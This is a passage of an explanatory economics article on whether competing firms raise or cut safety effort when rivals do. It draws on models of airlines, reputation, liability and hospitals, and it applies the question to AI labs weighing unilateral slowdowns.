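# Whether competing firms raise or cut safety effort when their rivals do, and what this implies for AI labs

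## What are strategic complements and substitutes, and how do they apply to safety?

Companies whose products can hurt people must choose how much to spend on preventing harm. A carmaker pays for crash tests and an airline pays for maintenance. An AI lab, meaning a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, pays for testing a model before release and sometimes delays the release. Safety effort means the money, time or staff that a firm uses, or the speed it gives up, to make harm less likely.

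Safety effort is a strategic complement if firms raise theirs when a rival does, and a strategic substitute if they reduce it. Which of these holds has become a pressing question for AI, where several labs build similar models at the same time and people disagree about whether one lab's caution would spread or just let another lab take the lead. Few studies directly measure how firms respond to a rival's safety effort. Most observe something related, such as a rival's accident or the number of competitors in a market, and interpreting those observations requires some theory.

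### Best responses and the cross-partial test

A firm's best response is the safety effort that gives it the highest payoff for each level of effort its rivals might choose. The slope of the best response is how much the firm changes its safety effort when a rival raises its effort by one unit. Safety is a strategic complement when this slope is positive and a strategic substitute when it is negative.

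The terms come from work on prices and quantities. In *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1983), published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1985, Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer asked whether more aggressive play by one firm, such as a lower price or higher output, raises or lowers its competitors' marginal profitability. For safety, the test is whether firm 1's next dollar of safety spending earns more or less once firm 2 has become safer. The test does not depend on firm 1's total profit, which may fall a great deal when firm 2 improves even if firm 1's next dollar of safety spending becomes more valuable.

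In symbols, let V(s1, s2) be firm 1's profit when the two firms choose safety efforts s1 and s2. At firm 1's best response a little more safety adds nothing to profit, so the derivative of V with respect to s1, written V1, is zero. Now let s2 rise slightly. Firm 1 has to adjust until V1 is zero again, which requires

V11·ds1 + V12·ds2 = 0, and therefore ds1/ds2 = −V12/V11.

Cooper and John (1988) wrote the slope this way in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, which applied the idea to unemployment. V11 is negative because each further unit of safety adds less profit than the one before. The slope therefore has the same sign as V12, the cross-partial derivative of profit, which is positive for complements and negative for substitutes.

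The test can give different answers for decisions of the same kind. Bulow and colleagues showed that competition in prices and competition in quantities can each involve either strategic complements or strategic substitutes, depending on the shape of demand. Safety effort is probably also a complement in some industries and a substitute in others, depending on economic forces that need separate discussion.

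### Two firms and one rule

Suppose two firms each set their safety effort, s, by the rule s = a + b × (the rival's effort). Here a is the firm's own desire for safety, which depends on its customers, its legal exposure and its managers' convictions, and b is the slope. Both firms start with a = 10, and then firm 1's a rises to 11 while firm 2's stays at 10.

| Slope b | Firm 1's effort | Firm 2's effort | Change in total |
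|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 20 → 21.33 | 20 → 20.67 | +2 |
| 0 (no response) | 10 → 11 | 10 → 10 | +1 |
| −0.5 (substitutes) | 6.67 → 8 | 6.67 → 6 | +0.67 |

The changes build up in rounds. With b = 0.5, firm 1 adds one unit of effort, firm 2 responds by adding half a unit, firm 1 then adds a quarter, and the total increase approaches 2 units. With b = −0.5, firm 2 instead responds by cutting half a unit, firm 1 adds a quarter, firm 2 cuts another eighth, and the total increase approaches two thirds of a unit. In general, for each unit firm 1 initially adds, its own effort changes by 1/(1−b²), firm 2's by b/(1−b²), and the total by 1/(1−b), provided b lies between −1 and 1. Cooper and John derive the same multiplier for the total with any number of firms, where b is a firm's response when all its rivals change effort together.

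Firm 1 ends up 1.33 units higher whether b is 0.5 or −0.5. The two cases differ only in how the rival responds, so someone who watched only firm 1, which moved first, could not tell complements from substitutes.

The multiplier also works in reverse. If firm 1's wish for safety falls by one unit and b is 0.5, total safety falls by 2. Complements can therefore produce a race to the bottom as readily as a race to the top, though people tend to associate them with the latter. A positive slope means that firms move together, and the direction depends on who moves first and which way.

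### Spillover, slope and level

The slope is easy to confuse with the spillover, which is the effect of one firm's safety effort on another firm's profit, whether or not the other firm reacts. In the notation above the spillover is V2 and the slope depends on V12. One does not determine the sign of the other. A profit function that yields the two-firm rule makes this visible:

V = a·s1 − ½·s1² + b·s1·s2 + c·s2.

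The last term changes firm 1's profit when firm 2 becomes safer, but firm 1 cannot influence it, so c drops out of firm 1's best response. Depending on the choice of c, the spillover can therefore be positive or negative whether the best response slopes up or down. A positive spillover might come from public trust in the whole industry, which benefits every firm. A negative one arises when the safer firm takes its rivals' customers.

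Potters and Suetens (2009), in *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, tested these four combinations in a laboratory. They had 110 students at Tilburg University play in fixed pairs for 30 paid rounds, each choosing a number between 0 and 28 that affected both players' earnings. The slope was 0.30 in half the treatments and −0.30 in the others. On a scale where 0 is the selfish equilibrium and 1 is the choice that maximises joint earnings, pairs averaged 0.45 with complements and 0.20 with substitutes. The sign of the spillover made no significant difference. The students were picking abstract numbers, so the experiment is evidence about slopes in general but provides no direct evidence about firms' safety spending.

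Even with substitutes, where moving the opposite way from a partner would have earned a player more in a single round, players in the experiment moved in the same direction by an average of about 0.14 units for each unit their partner moved. With complements, they moved about 0.31 units. Potters and Suetens attribute this to players who return cooperation for cooperation, and most of it came from pairs that eventually reached full cooperation. Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly may therefore follow one another even when doing the opposite would earn them more in any single round.

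Another confusion is to treat studies of whether firms in more competitive markets are safer as evidence of how firms respond to each other. More competition changes a, the firm's own wish for safety, and may raise or lower it. *Competition and investment* (Schmutzler, 2013) studied spending that lowers production costs, not safety spending, and found that fiercer competition can raise such spending, lower it, leave it unchanged, or lower it first and raise it later. For two identical firms, the effect on each is the change in its own wish multiplied by 1/(1−b), the multiplier from the example. If b = −0.5 and competition raises a by one unit at both firms, each firm's effort rises by 0.67, although either firm would have cut its effort if only the other's wish had risen. Evidence on how the intensity of competition affects safety is therefore compatible with either a positive or a negative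 b.

### Why underspending does not reveal the slope

Firms in an industry can all spend too little on safety whether safety is a substitute or a complement. One natural explanation is free-riding, which would make safety a substitute because each firm spends less when the others' spending already provides part of the benefit.

Suppose both firms in the example agree to raise their efforts slightly from the equilibrium. Each was already at its best response, so the change in its own effort barely affects its profit, and almost all of its gain is the spillover from the other firm's increase. With c = 5, the spillover is worth 15 per unit to each firm when b = 0.5, and about 1.7 when b = −0.5. Because it is positive in both cases, the firms would earn more if both spent more, but neither will do so alone if it takes the other's effort as given. Cooper and John prove that, whatever the slope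 of the best responses, if spillovers are positive at an equilibrium, some higher common level of effort would leave everyone better off.

The firms are then spending less on safety than would maximize their joint profit. Harm to bystanders, which may cost no firm anything, is another reason they may spend less than society would want. Both kinds of underspending can occur whether firms respond to a rival's safety effort by raising their own (strategic complements) or cutting it (strategic substitutes).

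Negative spillovers reverse the result. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several competing firms that build services on one provider's AI model and pay for further safety training themselves. These firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others. The model's profit formula also implies that, for given access fees, safety is a substitute. Lower costs are worth more to a firm that sells more, so a firm that has lost sales to a safer rival gains less from further safety investment. Safety can therefore be a substitute without firms underspending on it, at least by the standard of industry profit. The model covers everyday errors such as toxic output or unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks. The paper studies the level of investment under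 competition and has no data on how real firms respond to their rivals.

### Two stable outcomes

With a constant slope of 0.5, the two firms have only one equilibrium. Complements can also produce two, one careful and one careless, and either persists once firms reach it. Cooper and John show that identical firms can have several equilibria in which all act alike only if their actions are complements. They also show that the slope must reach at least 1 somewhere along the curve, so that a firm raises its effort by at least as much as its rivals do.

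All-or-nothing decisions easily produce such jumps. In *Interdependent Security* (2004), Heal and Kunreuther analyse airlines that screen their own passengers' bags but not the bags that other airlines transfer to them. They cite the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988. By their account, the bomb started on an airline in Malta with minimal security and changed planes at Frankfurt and London, where nobody inspected it because staff at both airports assumed it had been inspected in Malta.

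In an invented example of the model, each of two airlines has a 20% chance of losing 100 to a bomb in its own bags if it does not screen them. Screening costs 19. If the other airline does not screen, its transferred bags add an expected loss of 10.

- If the other airline screens, screening one's own bags removes an expected loss of 20. That is worth 19.
- If the other airline does not screen, the plane may be lost anyway, and a second bomb cannot destroy it again. Screening one's own bags now saves only a fifth of 90, which is 18, and the airline does not pay for it.

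So both airlines screen, or neither does. Each bears a cost of 19 if both screen and an expected loss of 28 if neither does, but when neither screens, neither gains by being the first to start. An industry can therefore stay in the worse outcome for years even though every firm is responding sensibly to the others. It can also tip into the better one if enough airlines begin to screen that the rest benefit from following. Heal and Kunreuther look for the smallest group whose change of policy would bring everyone else along. They find no tipping where protection is a substitute, as with vaccination. The more people are vaccinated, the less an unvaccinated person gains from the vaccine, and there is a single equilibrium, often with too few vaccinations.

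Some models of AI development also have two stable outcomes. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms may both race or both hold back when the risk of disaster is intermediate.

### Being careful alone

When a firm considers raising its safety effort without any agreement, the effects on its profit and on safety overall both matter.

If a firm commits to slightly more safety than its best response, the direct cost to its profit is close to zero, as before. For each extra unit, the rival changes its own effort by b, so the first firm's profit changes by roughly b times the spillover. With c = 5 and b = 0.5, a firm that commits to one extra unit gains 7.25 once its rival has responded. With b = −0.5, it loses about 1.1. Potters and Suetens note the same pattern in markets, where a firm that makes a cooperative move alone gains if its rival's best response is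 to follow, as in price-setting, and loses if the best response is to do the opposite, as in quantity-setting. The signs flip when spillovers are negative, as they are for a firm that sells itself as the safe choice and would rather its rivals did not match it.

If one firm commits to one more unit of safety effort, total effort changes by 1 + b, where b is the slope of its rivals' response. The firm's extra effort can therefore raise the total even when b is negative. At b = −0.5, the total rises by half a unit, and it falls only if rivals cut more than one unit for every unit the careful firm adds. But the total can be a poor measure of safety when harm depends on the least careful firm. In the example with substitutes, firm 2's effort fell from 6.67 to 6. If firm 2 is the one likely to cause a disaster, firm 1's extra care has made things worse.

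Much of the argument about slowing down AI depends on the slope of rivals' response, usually without saying so. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a fear among US labs and policymakers that a unilateral slowdown would cede the frontier to China. The worry is that rivals would not slow down in response, or would push ahead harder. Anthropic has said that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The researcher Geoffrey Irving sees uncertainty about how rivals would respond as a reason to try a unilateral pause. His *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) defends a plan in which one lab stops training more capable models before the others do, moves its staff to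 alignment and product work, and resumes training if the others don't pause in response. The lab would limit its losses if the slope is zero or negative, and would learn something about the slope that it could not learn from a theoretical model.

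## What makes a firm answer a safer rival with more safety, or with less?

A firm answers a safer rival with more safety if the rival's safety raises the value of the firm's own next dollar of safety spending, and with less if it lowers that value. A safer rival may take customers away, reassure a nervous public or stop passing hazards on to other firms, and these effects change the value in different directions. Economists have mostly modelled them one at a time. Their models show how a profit-maximising firm should respond to its rivals' safety effort, but don't measure how real firms have responded.

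### Taking customers from a rival

A firm that makes its product safer can expect to sell more of it, partly at its rivals' expense. Daughety and Reinganum, in *Markets, torts and social inefficiency*, model firms that first choose safety effort, then see one another's choices and decide how much to produce. Safety effort is an up-front investment, such as research into a safer drug. Customers know how safe each product is. They subtract the harm they expect to bear themselves from the price they will pay, and the firm pays for the rest through lawsuits, so all the expected harm to customers ends up lowering the firm's profit. With two firms, firm 1 earns

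N·q1·[α − β·q1 − γ·q2 − F(s1)] − t·s1.

Here s1 is firm 1's safety effort, and each unit of effort costs t. The two firms sell q1 and q2 units of their products to each of N customers. F is the production cost of a unit of product plus its expected harm, and safety effort lowers F. A customer would pay at most α for a first, harmless unit, and β measures how fast that amount falls as the customer buys more. γ measures how close the two products are, from 0 (unrelated) to β (perfect substitutes).

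Extra safety raises firm 1's profit in two ways. It lowers the full cost of every unit, and it makes the rival produce less, which raises the price firm 1 can charge. Daughety and Reinganum call the second gain the business-stealing effect. Both gains are proportional to firm 1's sales, which fall when the rival becomes safer. Firm 1 therefore responds to a safer rival with less safety, which makes safety effort a strategic substitute. Daughety and Reinganum prove this for any number of firms in their appendix.

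Suppose the products are perfect substitutes, α is 10, β is 1 and the full cost of a unit is 4 at both firms. Each firm then sells 2 units per customer. If the rival's safety investment cuts its full cost to 3, firm 1's sales fall to 1.67 units, so any further safety improvement at firm 1 is worth a sixth less. The same effect appears in Tsoy's model of AI services, where a firm that has lost sales gains less from reducing accidents.

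In the model, equilibrium safety follows a U-shape as products become more alike. It first falls, because each firm sells less, and then rises, because firms can more easily take customers from each other. For two firms, the model's formulas put the bottom of the U at γ = ⅔β, where the return on a given safety improvement is about 16% below a monopolist's. When the products are perfect substitutes, it is about 11% below. Adding firms always lowers each firm's safety. These results describe how the intensity of competition affects safety, not how a firm responds to its rivals' safety. The best response slopes down on both sides of the U.

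The slope of a firm's safety response to a rival's safety is zero if their products are unrelated. It should also be zero if nobody can see safety, since an improvement that customers and rivals don't notice doesn't change sales. *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2016) describes a model by Baumann and Friehe in which hidden safety removes the business-stealing motive and firms invest too little. The sign of the slope is harder to determine when firms compete on price. When one firm becomes safer, its rivals cut their prices, which reduces that firm's gain from safety, but the proof of a negative slope covers only firms that compete on quantity. The slope could turn positive through this channel only if a rival's safety raised the firm's own sales, perhaps by bringing back customers who had given up on the product.

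### Keeping a distance to protect prices

In Daughety and Reinganum's model, customers are identical. If customers differ in how much they will pay for safety, firms have a reason to offer different levels of it. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* makes this argument about airlines, following work by Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Two airlines choose their safety levels first and their fares second. If they choose the same level, passengers take the cheaper flight and fares fall to cost. If one airline is clearly safer, it can charge more to the passengers who care most about safety, and the other can serve the rest without matching every fare cut.

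Call the safety levels SH and SL, and let c(S) be the cost per passenger of safety level S. Passengers' valuations of safety, θ, spread evenly between θmin and θmax, a range one unit wide, and every passenger flies. A passenger is indifferent between the airlines when θ equals (pH − pL)/(SH − SL), the extra fare per unit of extra safety. Each airline then sets its most profitable fare, given the other's:

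pH = [2c(SH) + c(SL) + (2θmax − θmin)(SH − SL)]/3

pL = [c(SH) + 2c(SL) + (θmax − 2θmin)(SH − SL)]/3

The last term in each equation grows with the safety gap. Suppose θ runs from 0.5 to 1.5, and the safer airline is 10 points safer and spends 12 per passenger, while its rival spends 6. Their fares are then 18.33 and 9.67, and their margins are 6.33 and 3.67. If the less safe airline closes half the gap, which raises its cost to 9, both margins halve. Savage concludes that the airlines should differentiate as much as they can.

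It is tempting to read this as strategic substitution, since each airline wants to be where the other is not. But wanting a gap says little about how a firm responds when its rival moves. Suppose the cost per passenger is kS²/2, so that each further unit of safety costs more than the last. Putting the fares above into each airline's profit gives these best responses:

SH = SL/3 + 2(2θmax − θmin)/(3k)

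SL = SH/3 − 2(θmax − 2θmin)/(3k)

Both slopes are +⅓, so each airline raises its safety by one unit when its rival improves by three. The safer airline does this to restore part of the gap, and the less safe one can follow part of the way without setting off a price war. Safety levels are therefore complements for small changes, even though the airlines are trying to differ in safety.

A large move by the rival can reverse this. With the same cost curve, an airline does best to be the safer one as long as its rival offers less safety than the average passenger would buy at cost. Once the rival passes that point, the airline earns more as the cheaper, less safe option, so its best response drops sharply. The strategy also needs customers who vary enough. By Savage's calculation, θmax must be roughly twice θmin, or the less safe airline loses money. If a regulator fixes fares, the airlines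 have no price war to avoid, so they compete only for market share and converge on a middle level of safety.

All of this depends on passengers being able to tell a safe airline from an unsafe one. They won't pay extra for safety they can't recognise, so in the extreme case every airline falls to the level of safety that minimises its own costs, where one more dollar of prevention saves exactly one dollar of expected crash costs. A rival's hidden improvement changes neither fares nor sales, so it gives other airlines no reason to change their own safety effort, and the slope is zero. Savage doubts that all real airlines are at this level, partly because passengers can recognise a notorious carrier. He also notes that an airline with a respectable name may be tempted to cut prevention and keep charging the normal fare, possibly for years, because crashes are rare.

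### Sharing a reputation

After a firm has an accident, its customers may switch to its rivals (the switching effect), or the whole industry may lose demand or trust (the contagion effect). Under contagion, each firm's care also protects its rivals' reputations. Whether firms free-ride on each other's care depends on how the damage from several accidents adds up.

Baniak and Grajzl (2012), in *Equilibrium and Welfare in a Model of Torts with Industry Reputation Effects*, assume that each further accident hurts more than the last, because a public that has already taken fright reacts more strongly. In their model, n identical firms each decide whether to pay for a precaution that removes their own accident risk, P. After j accidents in the industry, every firm loses ½αj² + βj, where α and β are positive and measure how strongly the public reacts. If m other firms are careless, a firm's own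 precaution saves it an expected reputational loss of

αP²·m + ½αP + βP.

This grows with m. Care pays more when fewer rivals take it, so care is a substitute.

With ten firms, P = 0.1, α = 20 and β = 10, the first accident costs every firm 20 and the second adds another 40. A firm's precaution saves it 2 if all its rivals are careful and 3.8 if none are. If the precaution costs 2.9 more than it saves in expected damages payments, five firms take it and five don't. If a regulator then forces one of the careless five to take it, the precaution saves each firm that took it voluntarily only 2.8. One of them therefore stops, leaving as many careless firms as before.

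If every accident costs the same (α = 0), the saving no longer depends on rivals and the slope is zero. Total damage can also level off as accidents increase, without ever falling. Baniak and Grajzl dismiss a negative α as unrealistic because total damage in their formula would then eventually fall, but that objection doesn't apply to damage that only levels off. Suppose the first accident destroys the industry's reputation, costing each firm 50, and later accidents add nothing. Care is then a complement, because precaution is worth 5 to a firm whose nine rivals are all careful, but only 1.9 if all nine are careless, since one of them will probably ruin the reputation anyway.

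Whether a firm answers a safer rival with more safety or less depends on whether its own accident would harm it more or less when the rival has had one too. Customers who want to leave after an accident have fewer places to go if the rival has also had one. This can make a firm's own accident less harmful to it when rivals are careless, which gives it a reason to answer a safer rival with more safety. Azimian (2023), in *Contagion risk*, gives stakeholders a crucial role in how a rival's misfortune affects other firms, which suggests that a rival's accident could make a firm's own accident more or less harmful to it, depending on who is reacting.

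A careful firm in such an industry may also spend money on safety at other firms. Azimian, Kilgour and Noori (2016), in *Mitigating contagion risk by investing in the safety of rivals*, conclude that, in extreme cases, low-risk firms may gain by paying for safety improvements that their rivals would not find worthwhile. A firm that has already removed most of its own risk may get more from a dollar spent at a rival's plant than at its own. Anyone who measured only what each firm spends on its own safety would miss this response.

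### Passing hazards from one firm to another

Firms can also expose one another to physical danger, as airlines do when they transfer unscreened bags. The previous section used the Lockerbie bombing to show why two airlines may both screen or both not. Heal and Kunreuther's numerical example lets us compare that case with one in which an airline responds to a safer rival by doing less. An airline that does not screen has a 10% chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in its own bags. If the other airline does not screen, its transferred bags bring a 20% chance of the same loss. Screening one's own bags costs 95. The last row below adds an invented alternative, a system that costs 150 and also catches bombs in transferred bags.

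| Airline's choice | Expected cost if the other screens | Expected cost if the other does not |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 100 | 280 |
| Screens its own bags (95) | 95 | 295 |
| Screens every bag (150) | 150 | 150 |

Screening only its own bags saves an airline 100 in expected losses if the other airline screens and 80 if it doesn't. At a cost of 95, each airline therefore does what the other does, as in the earlier example. Screening every bag saves 100 if the other airline screens and 280 if it doesn't. If this is the only option and it costs 150, an airline screens only when the other doesn't. The hazard is the same in both cases, but whether a firm matches its rival or does the opposite depends on whether its precaution also blocks danger that comes from others.

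Heal and Kunreuther call these cases partial and complete protection. Their example of complete protection is El Al, which checks transferred bags as well as its own.

With more firms, the result depends on how the hazard spreads. A bomb explodes only once, so careless airlines can reduce the value of another airline's screening by at most 63%, a limit approached when there are very many airlines and every dangerous bag changes planes. A computer virus can infect every machine it reaches, and *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) notes that the incentive to protect one's own machine approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. The paper also covers deliberate attackers, who prefer weak targets. When neighbours put up visible burglar alarms, a house without one becomes a more likely target, so its owner has more reason to buy an alarm.

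Safety efforts aren't always strategic complements when danger can spread between agents. In *Network Security and Contagion*, an attack can cascade from one agent to the next, yet security investments are strategic substitutes, and agents who underinvest encourage others to overinvest.

### Weakest links and best shots

Several of these results depend on how separate efforts combine into joint safety. The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the terms "weakest link" and "best shot" for two of the ways they can combine, and Hal Varian later applied both, along with the case in which efforts add up, to the reliability of computer systems.

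Suppose a joint level of safety, J, is worth 10J − ½J² to each of two firms, and a unit of effort costs 4. A firm acting alone would choose 6 units, where one more unit of safety is worth what it costs.

Suppose joint safety equals the lower of the two firms' efforts, just as a dyke protects everyone behind it only as well as its lowest stretch. A firm then matches its rival's effort up to 6 units, since exceeding it would add no safety, and stays at 6 if the rival goes higher. The slope of its response is 1 up to 6 units and zero after that. Any common level from 0 to 6 is an equilibrium, so two firms can stay at almost no safety even though both would gain by raising their efforts together.

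If joint safety is the sum of the firms' efforts, a firm makes up the difference between its rival's effort and the total it wants. If that total is 6 units, the firm puts in 4 when its rival puts in 2, and nothing when its rival puts in 6. Each unit the rival adds leads the firm to cut one of its own, a slope of −1, which is pure free-riding. This result depends on each further unit of safety being worth less than the one before. If every unit were worth the same, the rival's effort would not affect the firm's choice.

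If only the higher effort counts, as when two firms look for the same fix and either can use what the other finds, a firm spends 6 units when its rival spends less than 2, and nothing when its rival spends more. As a result, only one firm spends anything. A small increase by the rival usually doesn't change what the firm spends, but an increase that takes the rival past 2 units cuts the firm's spending from 6 units to nothing.

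Heal and Kunreuther likewise associate weakest-link games with complementarity and best-shot games with substitutability. Real hazards rarely fit either case exactly. Two safeguards that must both fail before anyone is hurt are a bit like a best shot, because either can prevent the harm, while components are more like weakest links if any one of them can cause an accident alone.

### Splitting the bill for harm

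When courts hold several firms liable for one accident, each firm's payment can also depend on how careful the others were. Guttel and Leshem (2014), in *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability*, consider two manufacturers that each make one part of a consumer product. A part is defective with probability ⅔ if its maker takes no care and ⅓ if its maker takes care. An accident costs consumers 90. The makers must split the full cost in proportion to how likely each one's part was to be defective, so a careful maker pays half as much as a careless partner.

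First suppose the product hurts people only if both parts fail. Expected harm is 40 if neither maker takes care, 20 if one does and 10 if both do. Taking care lowers a maker's expected payment by 13⅓ if the other maker is careless and by 8⅓ if the other is careful. If care costs between 8⅓ and 13⅓, each maker will take care only if the other doesn't.

Now suppose either failure is enough to cause harm. Expected harm is 80 if neither maker is careful, 70 if one is, and 50 if both are. Taking care saves a maker 16⅔ if the other is careless and 21⅔ if the other is careful. If care costs an amount between those two figures, each maker will take care only if the other does.

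The makers also compete to look less risky than each other, since that reduces their share of the bill. Compared with a rule that splits every bill equally, the proportional rule raises the reward for care by 3⅓ in the first case and by 11⅔ in the second, whatever the other maker does. This makes care more attractive, but whether a maker copies its rival or does the opposite depends entirely on how the failures combine.

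Competition can still lead makers to match each other's care when society would be better off if neither took it, at least as measured by their combined expected cost. If care costs 16 and either failure causes harm, both makers take care and the combined expected cost is 82, compared with 80 if neither did.

The legal rule can also change whether a firm responds to a safer rival with more safety or less. Under a negligence rule, a firm that meets the court's standard of care pays no damages, so if only one firm is careless, it pays them all. In an example by Guttel and Leshem, the harm is 100, care costs each of two firms 20, and if both are careless, the first pays 90% of the damages and the second 10%. If the first firm were careless, the second would rather pay 10 than spend 20 on care. But the first firm takes care to avoid paying 90. This raises what the second would pay for being careless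 from 10 to 100, so the second takes care too.

### Learning from a rival's tests and failures

A firm may be able to use the results of a rival's safety test for free. Suppose two firms use the same component, which has a flaw that would cost each of them 100. A test costs 30 and finds the flaw half the time. If the rival isn't testing, a firm's own test is worth 50. If the rival tests and publishes the result, the firm's test helps only when the rival's misses the flaw, so it is worth 25. That is less than the test costs, so the firm prefers to wait. Heal and Kunreuther describe this problem for research in general rather than for safety tests. The more likely a firm is to benefit from another's success, the less reason it has to do its own research, unless being first brings some advantage such as a patent.

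Information from a rival can also make a firm's own safety spending more worthwhile. Suppose a repair costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 100, but the firm thinks there is only a 5% chance that it has the flaw. The expected loss is 5, so the firm won't pay for the repair. If a rival's published test then confirms the flaw, the firm will. The same publication could also reduce the firm's own testing, so a study that counted only testing or only repairs could get the direction of the total response wrong. Results that the rival keeps secret should cause neither response.

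Firms also learn from their rivals' failures. A firm that becomes more careful after a rival's accident may be responding to what it learned about a hazard rather than to the rival's safety effort. This learning might even coexist with free-riding, because a rival that prevents accidents gives other firms fewer to learn from.

### What would distinguish the mechanisms

Several channels can operate in one industry at once. If their effects on profit are additive, the overall slope has the sign of the sum of their cross-partials. Finding that firms follow their rivals would show that the positive channels outweigh the negative ones, but not which channels are operating. To identify them, a researcher would have to examine the conditions that turn each channel on or off or reverse its effect. Most of the observations in the table require data on what firms spend or do about safety, not just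 accident counts.

| Mechanism | Predicted sign of the slope | What would have to be observed |
|---|---|---|
| Winning customers | Negative with competition in quantities; zero if products are unrelated or safety is hidden | A rival's visible improvement takes sales from the firm, which then cuts its safety effort. Firms that share no customers with the rival do not react. |
| Differentiation | Positive for small moves if the cost of safety rises steeply; a sharp drop if the rival overtakes the middle of the market | Firms keep their safety ranking and their price gap, and each follows the other part of the way. |
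| Shared reputation | Negative if each further accident costs more; positive if the first does most of the damage | Uninvolved firms' losses after first and later accidents, together with their safety spending when a rival's spending changes. |
| Shared hazard | Positive if a precaution leaves the firm exposed to rivals' hazards; negative if it blocks them | Firms that exchange hazards adopt partial precautions together, but drop complete ones when their partners adopt them. |
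| Combined efforts | Positive for a weakest link; negative for a sum with diminishing returns; a drop to zero for a best shot | Extra effort by the least careful firm, by any firm or only by the most careful one reduces joint harm, and the others adjust accordingly. |
| Shared liability | Negative if harm requires both firms to fail; positive if one failure is enough; can be positive under negligence | Responses differ between firms that share liability for an accident and similar firms that do not, or change when the liability rule does. |
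| Learning | Negative if a rival's tests replace the firm's own; positive if they reveal a hazard the firm can fix | After a rival publishes results, the firm cuts duplicate tests or pays for new repairs. Unpublished results have no effect. |

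## How can a study separate a response to rivals from a shared cause?

Two rival firms' safety spending can rise and fall together even if neither responds to the other, because both may be reacting to the same outside event. Even good data on their spending may therefore not be enough to tell whether one firm is following the other. A regulator may tighten a rule for the whole industry. Two firms may buy the same faulty part from one supplier, which is one reason carmakers' recalls can cluster in time. A recession, a new technology or a frightening accident abroad can also change every firm's safety spending at once.

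### The reflection problem

In the two-firm rule used earlier, each firm's effort equals its own wish for safety, a, plus b times its rival's effort. If a new regulation comes into force and both firms raise their safety effort by one unit, three different accounts could explain the increase.

| Slope b | Rise in each firm's own wish, a | Rise in each firm's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 0.5 | 1 |
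| 0 (no response) | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 (substitutes) | 1.5 | 1 |

The researcher sees only the last column and cannot calculate b without knowing how much the regulation changed each firm's own wish for safety.

Collecting data from more places doesn't fix this. In a sample of many towns with two firms each, the firms might ignore each other (b = 0) while some towns care more about safety than others. If concern for safety varies as much between towns as between firms in the same town, an ordinary regression of one firm's effort on its rival's gives a slope of 0.5. If b is −0.5 and the variance between towns is four times the variance within them, the regression gives zero. Feedback between the firms distorts the estimate even when all towns are alike. If b is 0.5, for example, the regression gives 0.8, because each firm's effort also affects its rival's.

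Economists call this difficulty the reflection problem, after a 1993 paper by Charles Manski. *Do Hospitals Respond to Rivals' Quality and Efficiency?* (Longo, Siciliani and colleagues, 2017) uses his classification to give three reasons why neighbouring hospitals might have similar quality. A hospital may respond to its rivals' quality (an endogenous effect, which corresponds to the slope). It may respond to another characteristic of its rivals, such as their financial freedom (a contextual effect). Or the hospitals may share something that nobody has measured, such as a pleasant neighbourhood that attracts skilled doctors (a correlated effect).

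A researcher needs an event that changes one firm's wish for safety but not its rival's. In the first section's example, only firm 1's wish rose, so dividing the change in firm 2's effort by the change in firm 1's gives the slope. Such events are rare, and most researchers who study competition and safety don't look for them because they are asking a different question.

### Why market concentration and share prices don't reveal the slope

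Many studies have tested whether markets with fewer firms are safer. Shashoua, Sridhar and Mittal studied this for US freight railroads in *Safety in Numbers?*. Mergers and closures had reduced the number of the largest railroads from over 70 in 1975 to 8 in 2015. They compared the number of accidents in each state and quarter with market concentration, measured as the sum of the railroads' squared market shares. Their model controlled for lasting differences between states, the season, and yearly changes in each region. A 1% rise in concentration was associated with about 0.4% fewer accidents.

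That estimate draws on 40 years of data, but it has weaknesses. The sign reversed when Shashoua and colleagues kept only the largest railroads, and they attribute the reversal to leaving out part of the market. They found no significant effect on fatal accidents, but these are so rare that an effect would be hard to detect. They also had no figures for each railroad's mileage by state, so they divided its national mileage equally among the states it served.

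Even a perfect estimate would not show how one railroad responds when another becomes safer. Shashoua and colleagues attribute the improvement in safety to more capital spending, fewer employee hours and less switching of freight cars between companies. Switching can cause accidents, so a merger that makes it unnecessary can prevent accidents without any railroad changing its safety effort. The extra capital spending may well be safety effort, but they attribute it to higher revenue rather than a response to rivals. Longo and colleagues likewise note that more competition can raise hospitals' quality even if no hospital responds to the others.

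Studies of share prices after a rival's accident are closer to the subject because they relate one firm's safety to another firm's fortunes. Shashoua and colleagues cite research in which drug and car recalls hurt whole industries, a contagion effect. They also cite a switching effect, in which the main competitor of the food company Kraft tripled its sales after a salmonella scare at Kraft. Both effects are spillovers onto other firms' business rather than changes in those firms' safety effort.

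A rival's share price might fall because investors expect it to lose customers, to face stricter rules or to spend more on safety. Only the last is a change in safety effort, and a study can't tell from the price alone which of these investors expect. If the price doesn't move, the expected harm from contagion may have cancelled out the expected gain from customers switching to the rival. Accidents are also a poor measure of effort, because careful firms can have them through bad luck, and a firm that has just had one may be spending more on safety than before.

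### English hospitals and their neighbours

The most direct estimates of a slope come from hospitals. Gravelle, Santos and Siciliani (2014), in *Does a hospital's quality depend on the quality of other hospitals?*, studied public hospitals in England in 2009–10. The National Health Service paid hospitals a fixed price for each treatment, so they could attract patients through quality but not price. Gravelle and colleagues counted two hospitals as rivals if they were within 30 minutes' drive of each other, which left 99 hospitals with at least one rival. For each of these, they calculated the average quality of its rivals, giving nearer ones more weight, and estimated how the hospital's own quality varied with that average. Their method allows for feedback, and they controlled for factors including hospital size, labour costs and population density.

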